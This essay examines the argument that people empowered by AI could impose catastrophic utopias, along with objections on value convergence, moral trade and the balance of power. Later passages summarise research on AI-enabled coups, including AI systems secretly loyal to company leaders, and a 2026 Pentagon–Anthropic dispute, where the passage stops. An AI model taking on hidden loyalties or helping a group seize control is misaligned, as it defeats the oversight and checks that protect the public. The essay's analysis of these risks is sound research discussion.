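# Objections to the argument that people empowered by AI threaten human extinction

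## What does the argument say, and what do its authors say against it?

According to the human non-alignment argument, artificial intelligence may give some people enough power to bring about futures that most others would find catastrophic. This is one of several arguments that AI poses an existential risk. In the best-known one, the danger comes from an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the human non-alignment argument, the danger comes from what the system's owners want, and the system may do exactly what they ask.

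The name comes from AI Impacts, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded in 2014, according to the EA Forum. AI Impacts studies the likely effects of human-level AI, mainly the long-term ones, and Grace is its lead researcher. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) set out each argument in a few numbered steps, listed selected counterarguments and invited readers to vote. They warn that the ten are often not independent, since some use different concepts to describe the same route to the same disaster, so a reader cannot simply add them up.

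The wiki version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, has Josh Hart as a third author and defines the arguments it lists as reasons to think that progress in AI may kill off humanity or may "drastically limit human influence" on how the distant future goes. Everything else depends on this definition, which makes existential risk wider than the risk of extinction. It also includes a world in which everyone survives but humanity no longer has a say in what happens next.

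### The three steps

The entry on human non-alignment is short. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. People who broadly agree about what is good in the present world may, if they had much more power, choose outcomes that others would regard as catastrophes.
2. AI may empower some people or groups to bring the future closer to what they would choose.
3. So the result may be catastrophic by the values of most other humans.

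To illustrate the first step, Grace and Young imagine a utilitarian (who wants as much well-being as possible), a deep ecologist (who values nature for its own sake) and a Christian. In today's world the three might support the same policies. In a longer version of the example on the AI Impacts wiki, each has arbitrary power. The utilitarian might then replace the world with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, the deep ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might invest in magnificent churches. Each may see the other two futures as a radical loss. The fuller wiki page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, has a version with only the utilitarian and the Christian, who both work to reduce poverty now. The entry asserts that this kind of agreement could break down as power grows, but does little to explain why.

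Each person in the example does what seems best, without cruelty or hunger for power, and the others lose nearly everything they care about. In a June 2024 draft, AI Impacts used this point as the entry's title, "Normal people's utopias are catastrophic to one another". AI Impacts' overview *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, which Grace last edited in July, goes further and suggests that perhaps virtually anyone alive today would cause regrettable outcomes if suddenly given unprecedented power.

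All three steps contain the word "may", so if they are right, they show that such a catastrophe is possible but not how likely it is. One reader complained in the comments at AI Impacts that the whole list blurs this distinction, and the complaint is fair for this argument. The opening summary of the fuller page contains a stronger claim, that "many" of the people whom AI might empower would bring about what most humans would consider a catastrophe. In the more cautious July overview, AI Impacts discusses sudden empowerment together with the empowerment of plainly bad actors, and judges that the arguments raise the chance of such a scenario, "but not massively".

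The argument depends on two further conditions. First, AI has to empower people unevenly. If it made everyone more powerful to the same degree, the utilitarian would still have to deal with the Christian, much as now. Second, the people who gain the power have to want something for the world as a whole. A Christian who wants a cathedral in every willing town takes little from a deep ecologist, but one who wants most of the world's resources for the glory of God takes a great deal.

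*Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), examines the role of obedient AI in more detail. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI far better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. If such a system is aligned with some group *A*, its goals match the goals of *A*. It then ignores the aims of everyone outside *A*, and there is no limit to how badly it may frustrate them. People have always had unequal access to technology, but the paper stipulates that AGI would be powerful enough to let its controllers dominate everyone else. If *A* includes every being whose interests matter morally, however, the paper notes that the danger no longer follows from the concept of alignment alone. That is correct, but it leaves open what an AI should do when it serves both the utilitarian and the Christian and they want incompatible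 worlds.

### Neighbouring worries

Much human non-alignment is not misuse as Google DeepMind defines it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the company's safety strategy, counts a case as misuse when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, by contrast, the AI itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The utilitarian in the example does not intend to harm anyone, at least as a utilitarian understands harm. And if the empowered person is the developer, the harm does not go against the developer's intent. The paper's proposed safeguards against misuse are meant to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, so they also leave much human non-alignment unaddressed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "misuse" more loosely, for most situations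 in which someone pursues goals and gives other people's interests no weight, whether the goals are malicious or merely thoughtless. In that sense, human non-alignment is a kind of misuse.

A different worry is that a small group will use AI to seize power, for instance in a coup. The two dangers can occur together, since a coup could give someone the power to impose a utopia. But this worry concerns how someone gets control, and a coup is alarming whatever the plotters believe. The human non-alignment argument is about what happens once someone has control, even if they got it lawfully or by luck.

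The worry about dangerous tools is a separate entry on the list, "catastrophic tools". The argument is that some technologies other than AI would put humanity at risk if anyone developed them, and that AI will speed up their development and widen access to them. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* gives engineered plagues as an example and describes several versions of the problem. In one version, some people want destruction. Large projects have so far required many people, which has held back those that most people would refuse to join, such as genocide. If AI can do the work, a handful of people may be enough. In another version, an accident causes the catastrophe. In this argument, the danger grows with the number of people who have the tool. Human non-alignment is close to the reverse case, in which very few people hold the power and use it to build something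 they think is good.

### The objections on the list

Grace and Young give two counterarguments to the human non-alignment argument. The first, in full, is "Human values might be reasonably similar (possibly after extensive reflection)", which denies step 1. The words in brackets allow two versions of this objection. People's values might already be similar, in which case it hardly matters who gains power. Or they might become similar only after people have learned more, thought longer and corrected their mistakes. The second version is reassuring only if the empowered person does this reflection before acting on a large scale.

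The other counterargument is that the argument "applies to anything that empowers humans", and so fails to show that AI is unusually dangerous among desirable technologies and efforts. This objection is compatible with all three steps, since someone could accept that empowered people may bring about catastrophe and still deny that AI deserves special blame for it. Grace and Young partly concede the point. In the caption above the steps, they write that "This isn't a problem of AI", but they give a reason to worry about AI anyway, which is that it may confront people with the problem much sooner, "before we have tools to navigate this situation". Their case for singling out AI therefore depends on a claim about timing, which they do not defend further in the entry.

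The authors seem to have added their objections late. The June draft had none for this argument. AI Impacts marks the fuller wiki page as incomplete and last changed it four days before the blog post. That page contains only the objection about reflection, in a more tentative form: it is unclear that all humans would *not* substantially agree after extensive reflection. The objection about other sources of power appears only in the list.

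The entry omits several replies that many readers will think of first. One is that people who could do something catastrophic often choose not to. Grace and Young make a similar point under "catastrophic tools", where they note that developing a dangerous technology does not make its deployment highly likely. Another is that a catastrophe may not end humanity. They raise this under the "second species" argument, which compares humans faced with superior AI to animals faced with humans. They observe that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries have eventually become independent. They raise it again under "powerful black boxes", which is about AI systems that nobody fully understands, saying that the harms may not be large enough to threaten humanity. A reader at AI Impacts doubted that any of the risks on the list is existential,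 while accepting that each could do harm.

The nearest thing to an objection based on institutional checks is a remark in the June draft, under an argument about AI agents with bad goals, that human agents manage to coordinate even with very different goals. Later writers make the full case that laws, rival powers and divided authority would stop a would-be world-builder.

### What happened when people read the arguments

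While preparing the list, Grace and Young also tried the arguments on members of the American public. They ran four polls with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts told a reader that the participants were recruited through the online service Positly. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the procedure. Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the texts were the arguments from the list. The other was a control. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

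In the main round, participants saw no counterarguments. After reading, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3%, from an already high starting point (a mean of 24% and a median of 11%). The three arguments that raised estimates most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control through speed. AI Impacts describes these as the arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand. The arguments about bad new agents, which dominate much of the expert discussion, raised estimates less.

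This is weak evidence that the argument persuades people and no evidence that it is sound. If the 500 participants were spread evenly, about 45 read each text. At the average rates, about nine of those would have raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a few different answers could reorder the ranking. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says that it involved no careful error checking. The control text was third from the bottom in raising estimates but third from the top in how compelling people found it, and all eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3. These ratings are therefore close to useless for telling a good argument from an irrelevant one. The changes in probability look somewhat better, since the arguments the authors thought worst did roughly worst on that measure.

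In the first round, by contrast, participants saw counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Grace and Young think the counterarguments caused the drop, because estimates rose overall in the rounds that left them out. That is plausible, but these are 40 people spread over all the arguments, so perhaps four for each. The figures don't show how the two objections to human non-alignment affected readers, or whether readers weighed any objection on its merits. Just seeing a list of counterarguments may have been enough to lower their estimates.

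Counterarguments do not always have this effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an evening at Harvard at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin put objections to him. Afterwards, 33% gave a higher estimate of the risk, 7% a lower one and 61% the same. This result is not directly comparable with the AI Impacts poll, because the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, and the talk was about superintelligent AI in general. The most important difference may be that Soares could respond to the objections, whereas people in the AI Impacts poll read them without replies. A reader of the AI Impacts post had suggested printing a response under each counterargument to see how much of the effect would remain.

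## Would people still agree on a good future if they had far more power?

Everyday politics gives some support to the objection that human values are similar enough. Like the three idealists in Grace and Young's example, plenty of real people with incompatible philosophies back many of the same policies. An answer to the objection must explain why such agreement would end if people had far more power. For most of that explanation, AI Impacts relies on three earlier essays, by the blogger Scott Alexander, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and Grace. Grace's essay also contains some of the best support for the objection.

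### Why agreement may break down at the extremes

Alexander's 2018 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, begins with a statistical pattern. People with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness follow a similar pattern. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, so two people can mean slightly different things by "happy" for years and find out only when they have to decide whether a Finn or a Costa Rican is happier.

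Alexander suggests that people learn morality in the same way, from ordinary cases that nearly every moral system fits. Utilitarians and religious believers both think one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. He compares their systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a route as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map. He jokes that where the two moral systems diverge, utilitarians would cover the universe with rats on heroin, and believers would sing praises all the time inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

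Alexander concedes that the statistics don't show that one person's ideal world would be catastrophic for others. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, so by analogy that world should be pretty good for everyone else. Yet a religious believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable. To conclude that the result would be catastrophic, Alexander needs the further claim that moral systems give unrelated or opposite answers in unfamiliar situations, which he supports with a handful of vivid examples. He also limits the problem to people who, like him, think that morality depends on their own conception of it, since those who believe in objective moral facts can try to find out what the facts are.

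A more general reason to expect a split is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree in ordinary cases tend to diverge when someone pushes one of them to its maximum. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), sets out the reasoning roughly as follows. Suppose two people, A and B, each score possible worlds by how good they are. Among the worlds people can bring about today, the two scores rise and fall together. With far more power, A can choose from a much larger set of worlds, and in most of it the scores may be unrelated. If so, A's highest possible score gives B no information about the world that has it, and B should expect that world to be about as good as one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter probably contains nothing that B values.

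The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile in this way, so an AI with slightly wrong goals could create a future with almost no value. Carlsmith asks why the reasoning should apply only to AI. Some of his friends approve of "experience machines", which would give people wonderful experiences without any contact with reality, while Yudkowsky counts a future spent in them as ruined. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, think much like negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and the two groups even read the same blogs. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty universe. Classical utilitarians might also disagree among themselves about which exact kind of pleasure to mass-produce.

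Carlsmith calls the idea that all these people would come to agree on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He is right to ask for evidence, but the hypothesis that they would diverge needs it just as much, and he supports that one mostly with thought experiments. He also says that the Goodhart reasoning is not airtight, because people who use it would have to explain much more about when and why the two scores separate.

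### How much would a small difference cost?

The stock example of an AI with alien goals is one that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks that "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips", both in not killing everyone and in making the future a nice place to live. He traces much of the danger to the assumption that a single agent gets total control.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small differences in values are ruinous. She compares AI whose goals are slightly off with the variation among humans. People probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. A future run by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by some other human. Grace allows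 that you could still lose a great deal if you would judge your own ideal future vastly better than anyone else's, but she doesn't think it obvious that you would.

Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human values, such as the dislike of boredom. Without it, people might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave the nose out, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. She asks what a *slight* difference that led to disaster would look like, and whether it would be a disaster if a ruler valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy.

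Her comparison has a gap, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a ruler with vast power may search for the best possible world by some standard. Searching for the image that scores highest on some measure of "looks like a face" could produce a very odd image, even if the measure works well on photographs. So the comparison is reassuring about rulers who want a recognisable world with improvements, but much less so about rulers who want to maximise something. Grace describes the second kind in the passage that AI Impacts quotes on human non-alignment. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

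An invented example shows how many other things affect the size of the loss. A and B live in a world where A makes all the decisions. The first 10 units of resources go to public health, and each unit is worth 10 points to each of them. After that there is no more health to buy, so each further unit goes to a project worth 1 point to one of them and nothing to the other.

| Situation | B's points | The most B could get | B's share |
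|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, A decides | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 units, A decides | 100 | 1,090 | 9% |
| 1,000 units, A and B split the surplus evenly | 595 | 1,090 | 55% |
| 1,000 units, A decides, B's extra wants stop at 20 points | 100 | 120 | 83% |
| The same, but A gives B 20 units | 120 | 120 | 100% |

With 10 units, B has no complaint and cannot tell from A's choices that the two disagree. With 1,000 units, B is just as healthy but gets only 9% of what B could have had, although neither's values have changed. If B's extra wants are fully met at 20 points, A can satisfy B completely by giving up less than 2% of A's own score. The outcome therefore depends on whether wants are bounded and whether the winner shares.

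The example presents A favorably in one respect, because the health spending helps both A and B. A selfish ruler who could buy health for one person might leave B with nothing. The example also assumes that A's projects are merely worthless to B. If B hated them, as Alexander's believer would hate the drugged rats, B's score could fall below zero.

### Would reflection bring people together?

Neither boundedness nor sharing would matter much if A and B came to want the same projects. The fullest case against expecting this is *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. They ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, reach the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought they would,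 and that even a global dictator would have a good chance of getting things right.

Moorhouse and MacAskill regard present agreement as weak evidence that people would still agree if they had far more power. People agree about health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any goal, as the first 10 units are for A and B. People also have reasons to conform, since those with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to get others to cooperate. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation would feel much less of this pressure. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close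 together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

The image of the walkers assumes that nothing pulls them towards the same place. But many societies have come to reject slavery and accept democracy, which might suggest that something does. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this agreement may be the result of a single historical trend that could have gone differently, or a by-product of industrial economies and international trade. They add that much of the progress came from wronged groups who campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

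Their main argument is that, whether or not there are moral facts, people might not come to pursue the same future. If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Careful thinkers might then come to believe the same things, but the truth might strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people may avoid learning facts that would push them to act against their interests. If they don't, people may learn the facts and carry on as before. If anti-realism is true, there are no such facts, and people can converge only if their separate reflections happen to end in the same place. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is very unlikely, because ethics leaves so many details open. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.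 Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes and errors of logic that cause many moral disputes today. But people may choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, as politicians do now, or may not want to defer to the views they would reach after a million years of thought.

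This argument is persuasive against *exact* agreement, but the objection on Grace and Young's list requires only that values be reasonably similar. Missing the ideal future is a large loss only if a nearly right one is worth very little, which Grace doubts. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay, defends that assumption by arguing that the very best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. Some of its evidence comes from a survey in which over half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is weak support for a claim about minds and experiences that don't exist yet.

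### Do people's wants run out?

Perhaps abundance would lead people to agree on a good future, even if reflection cannot. Most people want things for themselves and also care, at least a little, about doing good. People tend to satisfy their selfish wants sooner, so very rich people might spend nearly all their extra wealth on others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, but the giving of today's billionaires doesn't support it well. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that return. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this figure as only weak evidence. They add that selfish wants may never run out, since someone might collect galaxies for their own sake or want bigger art installations than a rival has.

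Even if abundance did make people altruistic, it might make human non-alignment worse. The utilitarian, the deep ecologist and the Christian aren't selfish, but their plans for the world are the hardest kind of want to satisfy. In the invented example, a moral vision for the whole universe resembles the wants that never stop, while personal comfort resembles those that stop at 20 points.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are pessimistic about convergence, but they measure success against a demanding standard. *No Easy Eutopia* defines a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, and a mostly-great future as one with at least 50%. Extinction counts as zero. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would score one 20-billionth, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Hardly anyone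 would call that society a catastrophe. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse similarly warns against thinking of such low-scoring futures as barren, since they could be wildly better than the world today. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. That would be a huge missed opportunity, but not necessarily a disaster for the people living in it.

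Forethought defines amounts of value by the gambles a person ought to accept, and many people would also refuse the gambles that these percentages imply. If zero in the invented example stands for extinction, B should give up a healthy life under A's rule for a 10% chance of ruling alone and a 90% chance that everyone dies, because 10% of 1,090 is 109 and A's rule gives B only 100. Anyone who would refuse that bet has wants that level off, so they would lose much less under A's rule than the 9% suggests.

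So if people never agreed on a good future, that would be a catastrophe only for those whose wants really are unlimited, those who hate the ruler's projects, and those the ruler would not even keep healthy.

### Would the winner share?

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in moral trade, an exchange between people with different values that makes the world better by both sides' values. In an example from the EA Forum's *Moral trade*, Paul becomes a vegetarian, which matters a lot to Greg, and in return Greg gives 1% of his income to an anti-poverty charity, which matters a lot to Paul. On a larger scale, people with conventional tastes could turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave every other galaxy to the utilitarians, so that each group gets nearly everything it wants.

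Such bargains are easiest when people want different things. Two groups that both want to devote the universe to worship, but to different gods, have little to offer each other. For the same reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubted in 2025 that trade would achieve much between people whose wants all grow in proportion to resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill and two colleagues, argues that people with unbounded wants can still gain if they jointly fund something that all of them value a little less than their own favourite project. Suppose that A and B each control half of the 990 surplus units, and that a third project is worth 0.6 points per unit to both. If each funds a private project, each gets 495 points from the surplus. If they agree to put the whole surplus into the third project, each gets 594.

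The deal works only because B has something to trade. If A controls all 990 units, A's own project yields 990 points and A has no reason to bargain. Concentrated power is one of the obstacles Moorhouse and MacAskill list, and it is also the situation described in the human non-alignment argument. Moral trade is therefore a good reason to keep power divided, but it provides little reassurance once one group holds all the power.

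Trade is also vulnerable to threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. On views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked deeply into this problem and that there is little public writing on it.

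A winner might also share without any bargain. A commenter on Grace and Young's list observed that many people don't want their preferred policy everywhere and could be content with a small region of the universe. Most people already live this way, and the picture of rival utopias should account for that. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who fill their houses and backyards with paperclips. In a liberal society their neighbours leave them alone, however pointless the hobby seems. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do in their own sphere a "meddling" preference, and he thinks many people's ethics restrains such wishes even when they have the power to act on them.

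Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers come to own most of the universe legally, while everyone else keeps a secure and very large backyard. He would still regard this as a catastrophic waste of potential, but very different from killing people and taking their property. A critic could accept every step of the human non-alignment argument and have only this milder kind of catastrophe in mind.

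The reader's point has limits, though, because many moral views concern the whole world. A utilitarian who cares about all suffering, for example, has a reason to care what happens in other people's parts of it. The same reader suspected that the people who control powerful AI will be unusually likely to want everything. One reply suggested that those who care only about their own part of the world could join forces against anyone who tried to seize the rest. Another objected that people who want to win always beat people who want to be left alone. A further reply countered that international relations have hardly gone that way since the invention of nuclear weapons.

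## Is AI different from everything else that has given people power?

Schools, savings and power stations all help people get more of what they want, and some people want things that others would hate. If the human non-alignment argument applies to anything that empowers people, anyone who accepts it should also see universal literacy as a threat to humanity, and hardly anyone does. Grace and Young make similar comparisons elsewhere on their list. They respond to the argument that AI is risky because its effects will be very large by pointing out that the world's electricity supply also has enormous effects, yet nobody treats electricity producers as an existential risk. They respond to the argument about AI agents with bad goals by asking why corporations don't count as an existential risk.

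In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a 2024 reply to the list, an AI researcher accepts all three steps of the human non-alignment argument but says any sufficiently powerful technology poses the same problem. The researcher treats AI as a multiplier for whatever people already do, and argues that if people couldn't handle a new weapon designed with AI, they probably couldn't handle the same weapon designed by hand. This overlooks Grace and Young's point about timing, since designing the weapon by hand might take another fifty years, which people could use to prepare.

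A reader of Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* took the objection furthest. The reader argued that if adding powerful agents with different values is bad for those already in the world, then so is ordinary population growth, because every newcomer dilutes everyone else's influence. But the reader doubted that a world of 800 million people would be better to live in than one of 8 billion, even though each person would have ten times the relative power. The reader also doubted that a world of 8 billion people would be better than one of 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AI systems, as long as the AI systems weren't warlike and didn't form a coalition against humans.

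The reader's reason is that more people bring more invention, specialisation and trade, so each person's share of the world can buy more even as it shrinks. Another reader objected that over a very long future, a slower-growing population might become just as rich and leave today's people with a larger share. The first reader answered that without rapid progress they would be dead long before then.

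A third reader thought the comparison missed the point, because Carlsmith's claim was about Alice becoming dictator of the universe, not about her everyday choices making Bob worse off. This reply is right. Suppose ten groups have 10 units of power each. If population growth adds ten more equal groups, each group's share falls from 10% to 5%. If electricity doubles everyone's power, the shares stay at 10%. But if a technology multiplies one group's power by 100 and does nothing for the others, that group has 1,000 units out of 1,090, or 92%. All three changes empower people, but only the last lets one group impose its utopia on the rest.

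The objection works against the idea that power is dangerous in itself, but not against a worry about how much of it one group has. Earlier technologies sometimes changed the balance of power greatly. Steamships and machine guns helped a few European states conquer most of Africa, with results that many of the conquered would have called catastrophic. Someone who accepts the human non-alignment argument can therefore agree that it applies to older technologies too, but add that none of them gave one group control of everyone else.

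### From values to the balance of power

Carlsmith similarly observes that social order has depended partly on shared norms, but also on checks and balances and many other limits on what any one person could do. It never required everyone to have the same values. Because of these limits, people have not had to find out what their neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators. He suggests that the problem may be more about the balance of power than about whose values are right.

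Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting, since AI might upset the balance. Avoiding a single dictator isn't enough either. If many powerful agents compete and none of them cares about you, you may have nothing to offer them and no way to defend yourself. He concludes that good values need to be backed by enough power to protect them, which is much less than total control. One reader added that they wouldn't trust even themselves with unlimited power, because they knew of no way to make moral progress except among people of roughly equal power. If that is right, a ruler without equals would also struggle to do the reflection that the hope of convergence depends on.

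It is hard to predict whether AI will spread power or concentrate it. A commenter on Grace and Young's list noted that a few very similar companies in one state of one country have most of the influence over AI, and that its supply chain has many choke points. The commenter expected this concentration to last. Human organisations become unwieldy as they grow, which keeps any one of them from absorbing the rest, but an organisation that can mass-produce competent AI may not have this problem. The commenter also thought AI could strengthen checks on power. It could detect violations of nuclear treaties in satellite images, or inspect weapons programmes from the inside and report only violations, so that states could accept inspections without fearing for their military secrets.

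### Leaders who held back

People who have great power don't always use it, a point Grace and Young make about dangerous technologies. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it didn't use them to dictate terms to the Soviet Union. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945.

The period when only the United States had nuclear weapons offers limited reassurance. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test, and Nagasaki three days later. President Truman then ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. But Truman also had practical reasons for caution in the years that followed.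 The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and it was doubtful that they could have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. After 1949, leaders on both sides also had to fear retaliation.

Of these reasons, only Truman's horror would restrain someone who had no rivals to fear. But horror may do little to restrain the idealists in Grace and Young's example, because they would believe they were improving the world, whereas Truman knew that another bomb would kill a great many people.

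Even taken at face value, the record since 1945 doesn't show that the risk is tiny. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from a limited record. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, its estimated chance in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 81 years without nuclear use, that is 1/83, or about 1.2% for the next year. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one use is about 11% over the next decade and 50% over the next 82 years.

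The rule assumes that the yearly chance is constant but unknown, that every value from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. None of these assumptions is quite true of nuclear war. The danger was surely greater during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in a typical year of the 1990s, and few people would have started out thinking a yearly chance of 90% as plausible as one of 1%. Changing the assumptions also changes the estimate. A common alternative, which gives extra weight to very low and very high chances at the start, roughly halves it from 1.2% to 0.6%, while counting 1945 as a year in which the event happened doubles it to 2.4%. The calculation shows that eight decades of restraint are compatible with a yearly risk that few people would accept for long, though the 1.2% is not a forecast. There is no comparable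 record for powerful AI.

### People who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for many helpers has limited even dictators. A ruler needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, so all of them have some power to refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these jobs instead, and its owners might make it loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, and the ruler could eventually do without even the people who had helped in the takeover.

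The number of helpers a plan needs could matter a lot. As a rough illustration, suppose a plan fails if anyone involved refuses or exposes it, and each person has an independent 5% chance of doing so. A plan that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of going ahead, while one that needs five has a 77% chance. Real helpers aren't independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and a single refusal rarely stops an army. Large numbers of people have also carried out terrible orders many times in history. The need for helpers was therefore never a dependable check, though it has been one of the few that work even when the law has failed.

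AI might remove an organisation's need for people, and this answers the comparison with schools and power stations better than the claim about timing does. Wealth and electricity make an organisation stronger, but it still needs people. An army can have money to pay its soldiers and electricity to light their barracks, and the soldiers can still desert. No earlier technology has come close to removing the need for people across a whole army, government and economy.

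Forethought also warns that the leaders of an AI company might build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to them, or that a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves. It estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of its AI systems if they use computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

All of this depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as military strategy. The first two dangers also require governments or armies to put such systems in important positions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI to be blindly loyal by default, because many people will want it to follow the law. They worry more about rushed decisions. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers that obey both the law and the head of state, before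 anyone has settled which takes priority.

AI could also refuse illegal orders. Copies of the same system are likely to behave alike, so probably either all of them would obey such an order or none would. If none would, the ruler may have no other soldiers to turn to. For this reason, Forethought recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups test whether it does. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough military AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that such measures could make the risk very low, but that a determined leader might remove many of them first.

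### Many AI systems instead of one

*Ten counter-arguments* says the world would probably be worse off if only one country had nuclear weapons, and suggests that having many rival AI systems might likewise be better than having one. It therefore tends to favour open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, at least given what AI could do in 2024. It adds that people are "somehow handling things through governance" for other technologies and should do the same with AI.

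One of Forethought's main concerns is that a few people could keep a capability to themselves, and open models make that harder. But open models don't make everyone equally powerful, because a company with a huge data centre can run vastly more copies of the same model than someone with a laptop. Wider access also adds to the danger from catastrophic tools. The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't settle how much access is best, since the present nuclear balance is among a handful of states and few people want to extend it to everyone.

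The appeal to existing governance is weaker. Like the appeal to the nuclear record, it relies on past success, and AI may change the conditions that made that success possible. A commenter on Grace and Young's list gave the example of multinational companies, which can afford such large teams of accountants that governments already struggle to tax them. A company with powerful AI could put far more intelligence into finding loopholes. Regulators could use AI too, but they would need systems about as good as those of the companies they regulate.

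### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic strained several of these checks. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

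At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation under two laws. Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

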